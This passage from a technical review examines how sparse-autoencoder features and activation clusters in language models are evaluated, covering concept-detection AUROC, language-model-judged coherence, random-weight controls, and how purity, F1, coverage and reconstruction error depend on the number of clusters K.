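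A classifier that only counts words, without using the model's activations, does about as well on the benchmark as the best SAE feature. Texts written to include a concept tend to contain telltale vocabulary, so an AUROC of 0.91 is not strong evidence that a feature represents the concept rather than just the words.

### Clusters as concept detectors

Rumbelow provides the fullest test of clusters on these tasks, using Exemplar Partitioning, the version of leader clustering described earlier. Rumbelow calls the clusters regions and built five dictionaries of them from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it, each with a different distance threshold. Using the same selection rule as SAE-A, Rumbelow chose the region with the highest AUROC on the 144 training texts as the detector for each concept, then scored it on 72 new texts.

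The detector measures the cosine similarity between each token's activation and a vector that represents the region, then takes the maximum over the text. The vector is either the mean of the region's members or its exemplar, the first activation assigned to it. The detector does not check whether a token falls inside the region.

| Regions (K) | AUROC, region mean | AUROC, exemplar |
|---|---|---|
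| 226 | 0.889 | 0.866 |
| 686 | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 2,037 | 0.915 | 0.842 |
| 5,796 | 0.937 | 0.832 |
| 18,674 | 0.930 | 0.914 |

With region means, the score peaks at 5,796 regions. With exemplars, the score is lowest at the same K, then rises sharply. Rumbelow doesn't explain this pattern. Exemplars depend on the order of the activations, and each K has only one build, so part of the pattern could be due to chance.

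The best score, 0.937, is well above SAE-A's 0.911 and close to the 0.946 of the two methods that fit a direction to the labels. With region means, every dictionary except the smallest beats SAE-A. The similarity to difference in means probably arises because both methods produce the same kind of direction. Rumbelow subtracts a shared centre from the activations before clustering, so a region mean, which is found without labels, is roughly the average of a group of similar activations minus the overall average.

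The comparison with SAE-A isn't perfectly even. Rumbelow built the regions from the instruction-tuned model that the benchmark tests, whereas Wu and colleagues used SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2B. But the SAE had nearly three times as many candidates and about 1,100 times as much training data. The best dictionary scores only 0.006 higher than word counts.

Rumbelow's second test does use region membership. It applies SAEBench's probing tasks to dictionaries built from layer 12 of the base model and represents each text by the share of its tokens that fall in each region. The table compares the smallest dictionary, which has 203 regions, with the raw activation.

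| Classifier uses | 1 number | 2 numbers | 5 numbers | All numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of tokens in regions | 64.1% | 67.4% | 70.8% | 78.6% |
| Entries of the raw activation | 65.2% | 72.0% | 78.0% | 95.9% |

A single region is about as informative as a single entry of the activation, even though the entries have no special status, and five regions are clearly less informative than five entries. The single-region score rose only to 66.1 percent with 5,129 regions, which is little evidence that individual regions match the benchmark's concepts.

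A classifier that uses the whole vector of regions keeps improving as K grows. Its accuracy is 82 percent of the full-activation figure with 203 regions, 85 percent with 1,193, 89 percent with 5,129 and 90.5 percent with 20,295. Unlike a detector based on one region, the classifier can combine several regions that share a concept. These percentages somewhat overstate how much the regions retain, since guessing already gives about 50 percent accuracy. The regions retain about 62 percent of the full activation's advantage over guessing at the smallest K and 80 percent at the largest.

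Rumbelow also tested whether the same regions appear when the activations arrive in a different order. At each of three thresholds, Rumbelow built five dictionaries from layer 12, paired their regions, and measured the cosine similarity between the means of each pair. A simple statistic predicts which regions are stable:

D = log₁₀(n × c²)

Here n is the number of members and c is the length of their average after scaling each member to length one. If all members point the same way, c is 1, and it shrinks as they spread out. The rank correlation between D and stability was about 0.68 in dictionaries averaging 303 to 4,934 regions. Regions in the top fifth by D had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.83 across builds, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the bottom fifth. Most of D's predictive power comes from n, which alone gives a correlation of 0.62 to 0.65.

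A researcher could use D to discard unstable regions after a single build. Rumbelow has not yet tested whether doing so improves detection.

### More candidates for each concept

As with coverage on chess boards, a larger dictionary offers more candidates for each concept. This can raise its score in two ways.

First, the best of many features can score well by luck. Suppose no feature is related to the concept. On 72 texts with the concept and 72 without, each feature's AUROC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.048. If the features vary independently, the best of 226 would reach about 0.63, and the best of 18,674 about 0.69. On new texts, these top features would average 0.5. AxBench and SAEBench score the selected features on separate texts, so this kind of luck doesn't inflate their results.

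Selection bias can return if researchers select features on all their data before dividing it for cross-validation, because the held-out part has already influenced the choice. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) prevents this by repeating the selection within each training portion, and also includes a control with 20 randomly chosen features.

The second way persists on new texts because even a random direction usually overlaps somewhat with a concept's direction, and the best of many random directions can overlap enough to detect the concept. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with components frozen at random values scored almost as high as fully trained ones at k = 1 (0.69 against 0.72), and concluded that dictionary size alone can inflate probing scores.

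The benefit of extra candidates shrinks quickly, though. Kantamneni and colleagues found that width made almost no difference to their probes between 16,000 and a million features. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found that a trained dictionary did no better than an untrained one taken directly from a model's weights, even though the trained one was sixteen times as wide. In Rumbelow's results, the exemplar score fell as K rose from 226 to 5,796, and 5,796 region means beat 16,384 SAE features. The number of candidates therefore can't explain all the differences between dictionaries. Separating its effect from that of feature quality would require comparing dictionaries of equal size, or giving each one the same number of randomly drawn candidates.

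## Coherence judged by language models

Coherence measures how recognisably the inputs that activate a feature belong together. Metrics based on lists of concepts or records of board positions give high scores only to features that match something researchers thought of beforehand, but an unexpected feature can score as well on coherence as a familiar one. Dictionaries have far too many features for people to check by hand, so researchers usually have another language model judge their coherence.

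### Labels and predictions

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write a short label for what activates a neuron and then tested how well the label predicted the neuron's behaviour. This became the standard method, usually called automated interpretation. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, apply it to SAEs as follows:

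1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active.
2. Show a language model 40 short passages that activate the feature, with the activating tokens marked, and ask it for a label.
3. Give the label to a scoring model, which has to predict from it where the feature is active in other passages.

The third step has several versions. In simulation, the original version, the scoring model predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. In detection, the model only predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the feature activates on those tokens. Simulation costs at least five times as much as either of the other two.

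SAEBench uses a form of detection with 14 test passages per feature. Two contain the feature's strongest activations, two are sampled in a way that favours strong activations, and ten are chosen at random. The score is the share of the 14 that the judge classifies correctly.

For example, suppose a feature responds to the word "bank" in any sense, but its label is "financial institutions". The judge uses this label to classify four active passages and ten random ones. It recognises the three active passages about money but misses the fourth, which is about a river bank, and it wrongly marks a random passage about an insurance company as active. It is right on 12 of the 14 passages, or 86 percent. A judge that always answered "inactive" would be right on ten, or 71 percent, so the label's score is only halfway between that baseline and a perfect score.

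Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, use a rule that gives no credit for constant answers:

score = 2 × r₊ × r₋ / (r₊ + r₋)

Here r₊ is the share of active passages that the judge labels active, and r₋ is the share of inactive passages that it labels inactive. In the example, r₊ is 0.75 and r₋ is 0.9, so the score is 0.82. The judge that always answers "inactive" scores 0.

Different scoring methods can give the same label very different scores. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature labelled as web addresses with query parameters, which scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scoring model could easily tell links from other text, but it could not tell which part of a link would activate the feature. When people rated 81 labels, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection.

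### Why the strongest activations are not enough

Researchers often test labels mainly on a feature's strongest activations, which can make a label look much more accurate than it is. Suppose the strongest tenth of a feature's activations all involve bridges, while the rest follow no pattern. The label "bridges" gets a perfect score if all the active test passages come from that top tenth. Paulo and colleagues instead take ten passages from each tenth of the range, plus 100 inactive ones. The judge would then correctly classify only 10 of the 100 active passages but all 100 inactive ones, for a score of 55 percent, which is barely better than guessing.

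One real example is a feature for words like "buffer". Given only the strongest examples, the language model wrote a label about things that separate or protect. Given examples from the whole range of activation strengths, it wrote a broader label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy. On test passages from the whole range, the narrow label scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while the broad label scored 0.95 and 0.93. This difference would not have appeared if the test had used only the strongest activations.

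However, showing the labelling model a wider range of examples doesn't always help. For a feature about food, the model wrote a clear label from the strongest examples, which scored 0.89 on both measures. From examples across the whole range, it wrote a vague label about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 and 0.54.

An early audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), also found poor labels with good scores. It checked the labels GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL and found them far from faithful, even for the 0.6 percent of neurons that GPT-4 itself had rated as well explained.

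A feature's score also depends on which passages are in the sample. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measures this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 if each feature gets the same score in every sample. The table shows the results for detection on two models.

| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
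|---|---|---|
| Random draw of passages | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Source of the text | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |

With newly drawn passages, the ten features with the highest detection scores overlapped with the previous top ten about as much as chance would predict. Detection scores averaged over many features were steadier, staying between 0.655 and 0.688 on Pythia-160M across four sources of text. A dictionary's average is therefore more reliable than the score of any one feature, though van der Ben and colleagues found that these choices together affected scores more than the design of the SAE did.

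Detection was the most stable of the four measures. Fuzzing was unreliable throughout, and even rewording the label gave correlations of only 0.24 and 0.27. But fuzzing agreed best with people in the earlier study. The two studies used different models and judges, so it isn't clear whether fuzzing is unreliable in general.

### Actual clusters against decoys

A low score can mean that the feature is incoherent or that the label is bad. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* raises this problem and adapts existing scoring methods to work without labels.

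The 2026 experiment on recursive k-means in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, described earlier, also did without labels. Its author tested the cluster tree at six levels, from 64 to 2,048 clusters, along with a public Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 features for the same layer. Each trial worked as follows:

1. Collect the top 20 examples for each cluster or feature. For a cluster, these are the activations closest to the centroid. For an SAE feature, they are the strongest activations. Each example shows the token with up to 25 tokens of text on either side.
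2. Pick one cluster or feature at random and use its 20 examples as the actual set.
3. Pick 20 others and take one example from each to make a decoy set.
4. Show both sets to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, and ask which is the actual one.

Over 500 trials per configuration, the judge was right about 97 percent of the time for clusters and 79 percent for SAE features, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. Random variation between trials would typically move the SAE figure by about two percentage points, so it can't explain the gap. The judge's accuracy was already near its maximum with 64 clusters and improved only slightly with more.

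That is surprising, because a dictionary with a thousand times as many entries should have narrower and more recognisable features. The author suggests that the clusters had an advantage because they had far more examples to choose from. The table shows the author's figures for 64 clusters and the SAE, along with the same calculation for 2,048 clusters.

| Dictionary | Average candidates per entry | Share in the top 20 |
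|---|---|---|
| 64 clusters | 161,000 | 0.01% |
| 2,048 clusters | 5,000 | 0.4% |
| SAE, 65,536 features | 39 | 51% |

The judge saw only the most typical members of each cluster, but it saw about half of an average SAE feature's activations, including many weak ones. Weak activations are often hard to interpret, so the comparison favours coarse clusters. The near-perfect result at K = 64 shows that the centres of the clusters are coherent, but the other 160,000 or so members of each cluster may not be.

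However, the figure of 39 may be too low. It comes from dividing 2.55 million activations by the number of features, which is correct only if each activation counts towards one feature, and an SAE normally has many features active on each token. If the 2.55 million are tokens and L0 is 50, for example, the average feature has about 1,950 candidates, and the top 20 are the top 1 percent. The SAE would still be at a large disadvantage against 64 clusters, but only a small one against 2,048, and the author's explanation would account for less of the gap.

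A fairer test would give the judge the same fraction of each entry's activations, or 20 drawn at random from all of them. Random draws would also show whether coherence improves with K. The current test can hardly detect this because the scores start so close to 100 percent.

### Good scores on random models

A model with random weights has learned nothing, so features found in it should presumably score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models, copies with randomised weights, and the models as they were before training. As a control, they fed the trained models random noise in place of each token's usual embedding, with new noise every time the token appeared.

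Llama-3.1-70B labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. On the largest model, the AUROCs for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider on small models, where the randomised versions scored relatively poorly.

The control suggests that the randomised model's good scores come from features that identify single tokens. In a randomised model, each token still has its own fixed embedding, so its activations can identify it in later layers. An SAE can then learn a feature for the token "file", and "the word file" is a perfect label for it. When the noise removes the link between tokens and embeddings, the good scores disappear.

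People who defend SAEs make much the same point. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argues that single-token features are the easiest kind to label, and notes that all three features from random models in an appendix to the study are of this kind. The commenter also cites a 2023 Anthropic test on a one-layer model with random weights, which also produced many single-token features, but the researchers couldn't sensibly interpret the others. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

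Heap and colleagues provide evidence for this explanation. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as it would if features became more abstract. In randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. They argue that average interpretation scores can't show that SAEs find more in trained models than in randomised ones, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more.

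In their reply, the defenders argue convincingly for SAEs but concede the main criticism of the score. If single-token features are the easiest to label, a dictionary made up almost entirely of them can get a high average score. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs also score well on trained models.

Testing features for abstraction gives very different results from testing them for coherence. Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from an SAE on Qwen3.5-9B-Base and examined ten strong examples of each, all from different documents. A feature counted as high-level if at least six examples shared a concept that no surface pattern, such as a fixed phrase or punctuation, could explain. Only 17.2 percent passed, compared with 34.8 percent for an SAE trained on activations averaged over longer stretches of text.

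The decoy test has the same weakness as the other scores, because 20 passages with the same word marked are easy to tell from a mixture. The write-up of the k-means experiment lists a comparison with randomly initialised models among the checks still to be done.

### Single features and whole dictionaries

If a label predicts a feature's weak activations as well as its strong ones, that is good evidence that the inputs share a recognisable pattern, but not that the model uses it. The k-means experiment tested this by replacing the activation of a prompt's last token with one pointing towards a cluster's centroid, at the same distance from the overall mean. One cluster consisted mostly of the token "org" in Java import paths. After the change, the model continued the prompt "import java" with packages from the "org" family instead of the "java" family. The post illustrates this with only two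 clusters, so it doesn't establish how often the method works.

A low score doesn't prove that a feature is meaningless. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B with a detection score of only 0.6, because no simple description covered the texts that activated it. But when they activated it artificially, the model produced words about reputation. They call this an output feature, and suggest judging such features by their effects on the model's output.

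Coherence also can't show what a dictionary leaves out, because a concept with no feature gets no score. The 64 clusters could do just as well on the decoy test if none of them corresponded to French, legal language or emotion. Deleting the least coherent half of a dictionary would raise its average coherence, although the dictionary would then describe less of the model.

The scoring procedures also leave out some features. The decoy test drops any cluster or feature with fewer than 20 examples, and SAEBench samples only from features that are not dead. In one SAE with 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that 15 percent were never active in their 10 million tokens of text, so there were no examples from which to label those features. With longer passages, only 5 percent were inactive, so many of the missing features were not dead.

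Larger dictionaries generally get better interpretation scores. Karvonen and colleagues found this for every SAE design they tested when they increased the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. But scores for separating one concept from another got worse for most of the designs over the same range.

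## Why the scores disagree as the number of clusters changes

Some of these conflicts arise because the scores' formulas respond differently to K, the number of clusters. As K grows, some scores rise and others fall, largely regardless of the features. A researcher who doesn't allow for this can mistake an effect of changing K for a discovery about the model.

### Reconstruction error

The lowest error that k-means can achieve never rises when the number of clusters, K, increases. *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (Schubert, 2022) proves this by starting with the best solution for K centroids and adding a centroid at any activation that doesn't sit exactly on its current one. That activation's error drops to zero, and every other activation can keep its old centroid, so the total error falls. The lowest achievable error reaches zero once every activation has its own centroid. An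 actual run can occasionally do worse with more clusters, because the algorithm often stops at a solution that isn't the best.

How fast the error falls depends on the number of dimensions, d. If the data fill a line evenly, cutting the line into K equal pieces makes each piece K times shorter and divides the squared error by K². In a square, it takes four pieces to halve the width in both directions, and in d dimensions it takes 2ᵈ. Halving every width divides the squared error by four, so

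error ∝ K^(−2/d)

The general version of this rule is Zador's theorem, which describes the best possible centroids as K becomes very large. *Sharp rate for the dual quantization problem* (2010) calls the dependence on the dimension d the curse of dimensionality. Doubling K halves the error in two dimensions but reduces it by only 13 percent in ten dimensions and 0.3 percent in 512.

Real activations fall between these extremes. Shafran and colleagues measured k-means errors with 1,000 to 32,000 clusters, and the errors fell as if d were between 21 and 28. This range leaves out the Llama layer, whose figures have too few digits to estimate d. Heimersheim's results on Pythia-70M correspond to a d of 22 to 24. The activations have between 512 and 4,096 entries.

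Part of the explanation may be that activations stay close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *Quadratic optimal functional quantization of stochastic processes and numerical applications* (2007) notes that the error then falls faster than the space's full dimension d would imply. *Lossy Compression of General Random Variables* (2021) reports that the surface's dimension replaces d when the data is sufficiently regular.

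But the figures of 21 to 28 don't measure the dimension of such a surface. The theorem applies when K is very large, and even 32,000 clusters are too few to cut 15 separate directions in half. *Provably Near-Optimal PQ in the Extended Zador Model* (2026) points out that k-means departs from the formula when there are few clusters. For example, k-means can leave a direction with little variance undivided, which the formula doesn't account for.

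### Purity and best F1

Purity is the share of tokens that carry the most common label in their cluster. Splitting a cluster can't lower purity. Suppose a cluster has six nouns and four verbs, for a purity of 60 percent. If it splits into a group of five nouns and a group of one noun and four verbs, nine of the ten tokens carry their group's most common label, and purity rises to 90 percent. If each group instead gets three nouns and two verbs, purity stays at 60 percent.

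Purity is always 100 percent when each cluster contains one token. With k-means, purity tends to rise as the number of clusters, K, increases, though it can sometimes fall, as coverage can. Higher purity at a higher K is therefore weak evidence that the clusters are better.

F1 behaves differently because it includes recall. If a cluster has m tokens, a concept has n, and they share s, then precision is s/m and recall is s/n, which gives

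F1 = 2s / (m + n)

A cluster of m tokens and a concept of n tokens can't share more tokens than the smaller of the two contains, so F1 is at most 2 × min(m, n) / (m + n). A high score therefore requires a cluster about the same size as the concept. Suppose a concept makes up 1 percent of all tokens. With 100 clusters, the average cluster is the same size as the concept and could reach an F1 of 1. With 10,000 clusters, the average cluster is a hundred times smaller than the concept, and its F1 can't exceed 0.02.

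Karvonen and colleagues define coverage as the average of the best F1 for each concept. Coverage tends to rise with the number of clusters, K, while the clusters are larger than the concepts, and to fall once the clusters are smaller.

### A concept with four parts

Suppose 100 tokens name animals, with 25 each for dogs, cats, horses and birds. The five concepts on the list are "animals" and the four kinds of animal. The table shows how the scores change as we split the tokens into more clusters of equal size.

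| K | Contents of each cluster | Squared error | F1 for "animals" | F1 for each kind | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All animals | 204 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Two kinds | 104 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | One kind | 4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 20 | Five tokens of one kind | 2 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 100 | One token | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

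With one cluster, "animals" has a perfect match. For each of the four kinds, such as "dogs", the same cluster has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.4. Coverage is (1 + 4 × 0.4)/5, or 0.52. With four clusters, each kind has a perfect match, but the best cluster for "animals" has a recall of only 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4, so coverage is (4 × 1 + 0.4)/5, or 0.88. With 100 clusters, each cluster has perfect precision but very low recall.

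The errors are for hypothetical activations that lie in a plane. Each kind forms a 5 × 5 grid with a spacing of 1, and the centres of the four grids are the corners of a square with sides of 20. With K = 20, each cluster is one column of a grid.

The last column uses the board-reconstruction rule, which gives each token every label for which its cluster has a precision of at least 0.95. With one or two clusters, the rule labels each dog as an animal but omits its other label, dog, so the F1 for each token is 0.67. With four or more clusters, the rule recovers both labels for every token.

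The scores disagree even though they all correctly describe the same clusters. As the number of clusters rises from 4 to 100, the error falls from 4 to 0, board reconstruction stays perfect, and coverage falls from 0.88 to 0.07. Purity for the label "animal" is always 100 percent, because every cluster contains only animals, however many clusters there are.

The peak in coverage at K = 4 depends on the list of concepts. If "animals" were the only entry, coverage would be 1 with a single cluster and would fall as K increased. Because the list has four kinds and only one broad concept, average coverage is highest at the K that best covers the four kinds.

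Matching by a purity threshold gives another pattern. Under the rule of Hawasly and colleagues, one or two clusters would cover one of the five labels, and four clusters would cover all five. With 20 clusters of five tokens each, coverage would drop to zero because no cluster would have the minimum of six different words.

The perfect board reconstruction at K = 100 is partly an artifact of testing the rule on the same tokens used to set it. A cluster with one token has a precision of 1 for any label on that token, even a random one. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by testing on separate games.

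Coverage falls at high K only because the broad cluster disappears when it splits. A dictionary with overlapping features could hold "animals" and all four kinds at once, for a coverage of 1. So could a cluster tree, if researchers kept every level and matched each concept to its best branch. An SAE can add narrow features without losing the broad ones, which may be why the wider SAEs had higher coverage in the board-game experiments.

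Real data can show a gap like the one in the example. Rumbelow used Exemplar Partitioning to group the last-token activations of 1,176 harmful prompts and 1,176 benign ones. At the layers that separated them best, 99 percent of the harmful prompts in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, and all of them in Llama-3.1-8B, fell in regions with no benign prompts. Pooling these regions would identify the harmful prompts almost perfectly. But Gemma had 37 such regions, averaging 31.5 prompts each, and Llama had 91, averaging 12.9. For the concept "harmful", a region of average size has an F1 of only 0.05 in Gemma and 0.02 in Llama.

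Both dictionaries had about 160 regions, so K doesn't explain the difference between the models. Llama's dictionary divides harmful prompts more finely, while Gemma's does so for benign ones. Small regions don't explain the purity either, because when Rumbelow clustered the prompts by wording into the same number of clusters, only 27 percent of the harmful prompts landed in clusters that contained only harmful prompts.

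### Features that never get their own cluster

Increasing K doesn't guarantee that every concept gets a cluster. Rumbelow explains this by assuming that an activation is a weighted sum of features, so two activations are close together if they share the features with the largest weights. Suppose the activation of a colour word depends mostly on the colour, less on the language of the sentence, and least on the word's grammatical role. A coarse clustering has one cluster per colour. A finer one splits each colour by language, and a still finer one splits those clusters by role, so there is never one cluster for all the French words.

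With ten colours, two languages and three roles, all equally common, splitting by colour gives 10 regions, adding language gives 20, and adding role gives 60. The best F1 of any single region for "French" is 0.17 with 10 regions, 0.18 with 20 and 0.06 with 60. But a classifier that can combine regions identifies French words perfectly with 20 or 60 regions. An SAE could in principle represent all three properties with 10 + 2 + 3 = 15 features.

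This may explain why, in Rumbelow's probing tests, a larger K barely helped the classifier limited to one region but kept improving the one that used all regions.

### Coherence without purity

Coherence should also improve with K at first, because narrower clusters are easier to recognise. But coherent clusters need not be pure. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) clusters the activations of models solving maths problems and compares the clusters with the problems' topics. It found that 36.9 percent of these clusters were topic-pure, compared with 81.8 percent of clusters built from the words of the same solutions.

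Two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, then judged whether the solutions in each of the 225 clusters and 80 control groups shared an approach. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, both judges found about 90 percent of the clusters coherent. The clusters grouped solutions by how they kept track of quantities, and the same method can occur in problems on any topic.

Low purity can mean that K is too small, or that the labels describe a different property from the one the clusters are based on. Raising K would tend to increase purity in both cases, so an increase in purity doesn't show which explanation is right.

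The paper also reports the adjusted Rand index, which is less affected by this problem. The index measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of items belongs together, minus the agreement expected by chance. Unlike purity, it falls to zero when every item has its own cluster. It was 0.10 for the activation clusters and 0.38 for the text clusters.

### A search for the number of reasoning categories

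Constantin Venhoff and colleagues used language-model judges to choose K, the number of clusters, in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They wanted a short list of the kinds of step that reasoning models take as they write out their thinking before answering. The 2026 version of the paper covers nine models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

The researchers collected about 430,000 sentences of reasoning on 12,102 exam questions and averaged the activations within each sentence. They then trained TopK SAEs with K features, where K ranged from 5 to 50 in steps of 5, and three features were active per sentence. They did this at six layers per model, giving 60 combinations of layer and K for each model. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to write a title and description for each feature, based on 100 sentences with the strongest activations and 100 random ones from the same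 category.

A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each list of categories in three ways:

- **Consistency.** The judge reads a category's description and decides which sentences belong to it, from a mixture of sentences inside and outside the category. The score is the F1 of these decisions, averaged over the categories.
- **Completeness.** The judge rates from 0 to 10 how well a sentence fits the category the SAE assigned to it.
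- **Independence.** The judge rates the similarity of every pair of categories from 0 to 10. The score is the share of pairs with a similarity below 5.

The combined score is the average of the three. It tended to be high with many categories, but Venhoff and colleagues saw the improvement level off between 10 and 20. For each model, they chose a combination near that point, partly because more categories would need more computation. They used 5 categories for one model, 10 for four models and 15 for another four.

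The location of the bend is evidently open to interpretation. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers chose 25 categories for the smallest DeepSeek model, at the same layer where they later chose 15. That version also gives the best number as 15 to 25 in one passage and 10 to 20 in another.

The appendices give the definitions and prompts for all three components but don't report their scores separately. This matters because independence would rise with K even if the categories stayed just as redundant. Suppose every category has exactly one near-duplicate. Among K categories there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, of which K/2 are near-duplicates, so

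independence = 1 − 1/(K − 1)

If each category has one near-duplicate, independence is 0.889 with 10 categories, 0.947 with 20 and 0.980 with 50. The score rises even though every category is still redundant, because near-duplicates make up a smaller share of the pairs. To keep independence at 0.889 with 50 categories, each one would need more than five near-duplicates.

The formula also produces a curve that levels off, with nearly two-thirds of the increase between 10 and 50 categories occurring by 20. A bend between 10 and 20 could therefore appear without any change in how the model reasons. Without separate scores, there is no way to tell how much of the observed bend comes from this effect.

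Some categories are near-duplicates. One list of ten includes both "Performing Calculation Steps" and "Calculation Steps", and another has "Recalling Scientific Laws and Formulas" and "Recalling Formulas". Venhoff and colleagues first tried to measure independence by the angles between each SAE's directions, but the cosine similarities were close to 1 for all the SAEs, so they didn't distinguish one SAE from another.

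Consistency can have the same bias. Suppose half of the test sentences belong to a category, the rest come evenly from all the others, and the judge's only mistake is to accept those from the near-duplicate. With 10 categories, the near-duplicate supplies one in nine of the outside sentences and F1 is 0.947, while with 50 it supplies one in 49 and F1 is 0.990.

The name "completeness" is misleading because the score measures how well sentences fit their categories. A single category called "reasoning step" would fit every sentence and could score 10. A missing behaviour lowers the score only because its sentences fit poorly, and the drop is proportional to how common they are. If 2 percent of sentences corrected an earlier step and got a 2 because no category suited them, while all others got an 8, the average would be 7.88 instead of 8.

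The list of five categories for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for example, includes computing numbers, conditional reasoning, restating the problem, recalling facts, and remarks such as "let me think", but not stating a conclusion, which several of the other lists include. When Venhoff and colleagues later used the categories to steer a model on two maths benchmarks, two of the five accounted for at least 99 percent of the interventions.

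The combined score adds another complication because it rescales each metric within each model, setting the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. If consistency ranged only from 0.80 to 0.82 and independence ranged from 0.5 to 1, those two differences would count equally.

The judges themselves agreed moderately with people, with agreement statistics of 0.45 to 0.52. On clearly defined categories, agreement was much better, at 0.80 and 0.92. In another check, a person wrote titles and descriptions for 15 categories without seeing the model's. Eight matched, six partly matched and one did not. (The published list for that model has only 10 categories, so the person apparently worked from a different one.)

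The categories do capture something useful. For two of the nine models, Venhoff and colleagues steered the original model, from before reasoning training, with a direction for each category. This closed about 77 percent of the gap in accuracy on maths problems, compared with 20 to 28 percent when they chose the category at random. But none of their controls varied K, so the experiment supports having categories without showing how many there should be. The earlier version of the paper acknowledges that other clustering methods or handwritten lists would probably have worked too.

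### Rules for choosing K

The elbow method is unreliable in high dimensions because the error curve may have no natural bend. If the error falls as K^(−2/d), every doubling of K reduces it by the same proportion. The curve still looks bent on an ordinary plot, but where it seems to bend depends on the range of K plotted. Schubert found similar curves for data with three clear clusters, a single round cloud and evenly spread points.

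Several alternatives are meant to correct for the expected fall in error. The jump method raises the error to the power of −d/2. If the error follows the formula above, the result grows in proportion to K when the data have no clusters, so an unusually large increase from one K to the next suggests real structure. However, the researcher has to know d. For Gemma-2-2B, the power would be −1,152 with all 2,304 dimensions, but only about −11 to −14 with the values of d estimated earlier.

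The table lists what these and other rules assume.

| Rule | How it chooses K | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Elbow | Where the error curve bends | Clusters distinct enough to cause a bend, and a plotted range that doesn't create one |
| Jump method | Where the transformed error takes its largest step | A known number of dimensions |
| Silhouette | Where points are closest to their own cluster relative to the next | At least two clusters, compact and well separated |
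| Variance ratio | Where variance between clusters is largest relative to variance within them, adjusted for K | At least two clusters, round and about equally spread out |
| Bayesian information criterion (BIC) | Where a better fit no longer justifies the penalty for another cluster | A statistical model that suits the clusters, usually round normal distributions |
| Gap statistic | Where the error stops gaining on that of clustered random data | Uniform random data as a fair baseline |
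| Distance threshold | As many regions as the threshold produces | One distance that suits the whole space |
| Highest coverage | Where clusters best match the labelled concepts | A list with the right level of detail |

Schubert recommends the variance ratio, BIC or the gap statistic over the elbow method, and tested all of them on small artificial datasets. For data with 25 partly overlapping clusters, the variance ratio correctly gave 25. The silhouette method gave 21 because it left touching clusters joined. Kneedle, a program that detects elbows automatically, gave 8 when the largest number of clusters tried was 50, and 10 when it was 100.

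The methods did worse on evenly spread points. The silhouette method gave 4 clusters, the variance ratio 9 or 20, and the gap statistic 14 or 21, depending on the range of K. Only a corrected version of BIC gave 1, though Schubert notes that a careful user would also have noticed a problem from the low variance-ratio scores. Activations are much less tidy than these datasets, and both the elbow and silhouette methods had already failed on BERT.

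Schubert concludes that cluster analysis has no optimal solution, only several that may be interesting. In the data with 25 clusters, the biggest structural improvement came at K = 8, when a distant group separated from the rest, while K = 25 gave the finest real divisions. Either could be the better choice, depending on how the clusters will be used.

### Expected and measured changes

The table compares the expected effect of a larger K with the results of experiments that varied K. For SAEs, K is the dictionary width.

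| Measure | Expected as K grows | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | The best achievable error never rises, and reaches zero with one cluster per activation | K-means error fell by 5 to 7 percent per doubling from 1,000 to 32,000 clusters (Shafran and colleagues) |
| Purity | Tends to rise to 100 percent | No sweep; Hawasly and colleagues kept K at 600 for the related measure of alignment |
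| Coverage by purity threshold | Rises as clusters split, until they are too small to count | No sweep; Hawasly and colleagues kept K at 600 |
| Coverage by mean best F1 | With clusters, rises until they match the concepts in size, then falls | Rose in SAEs from 4,096 to 8,192 features (Karvonen and colleagues) |
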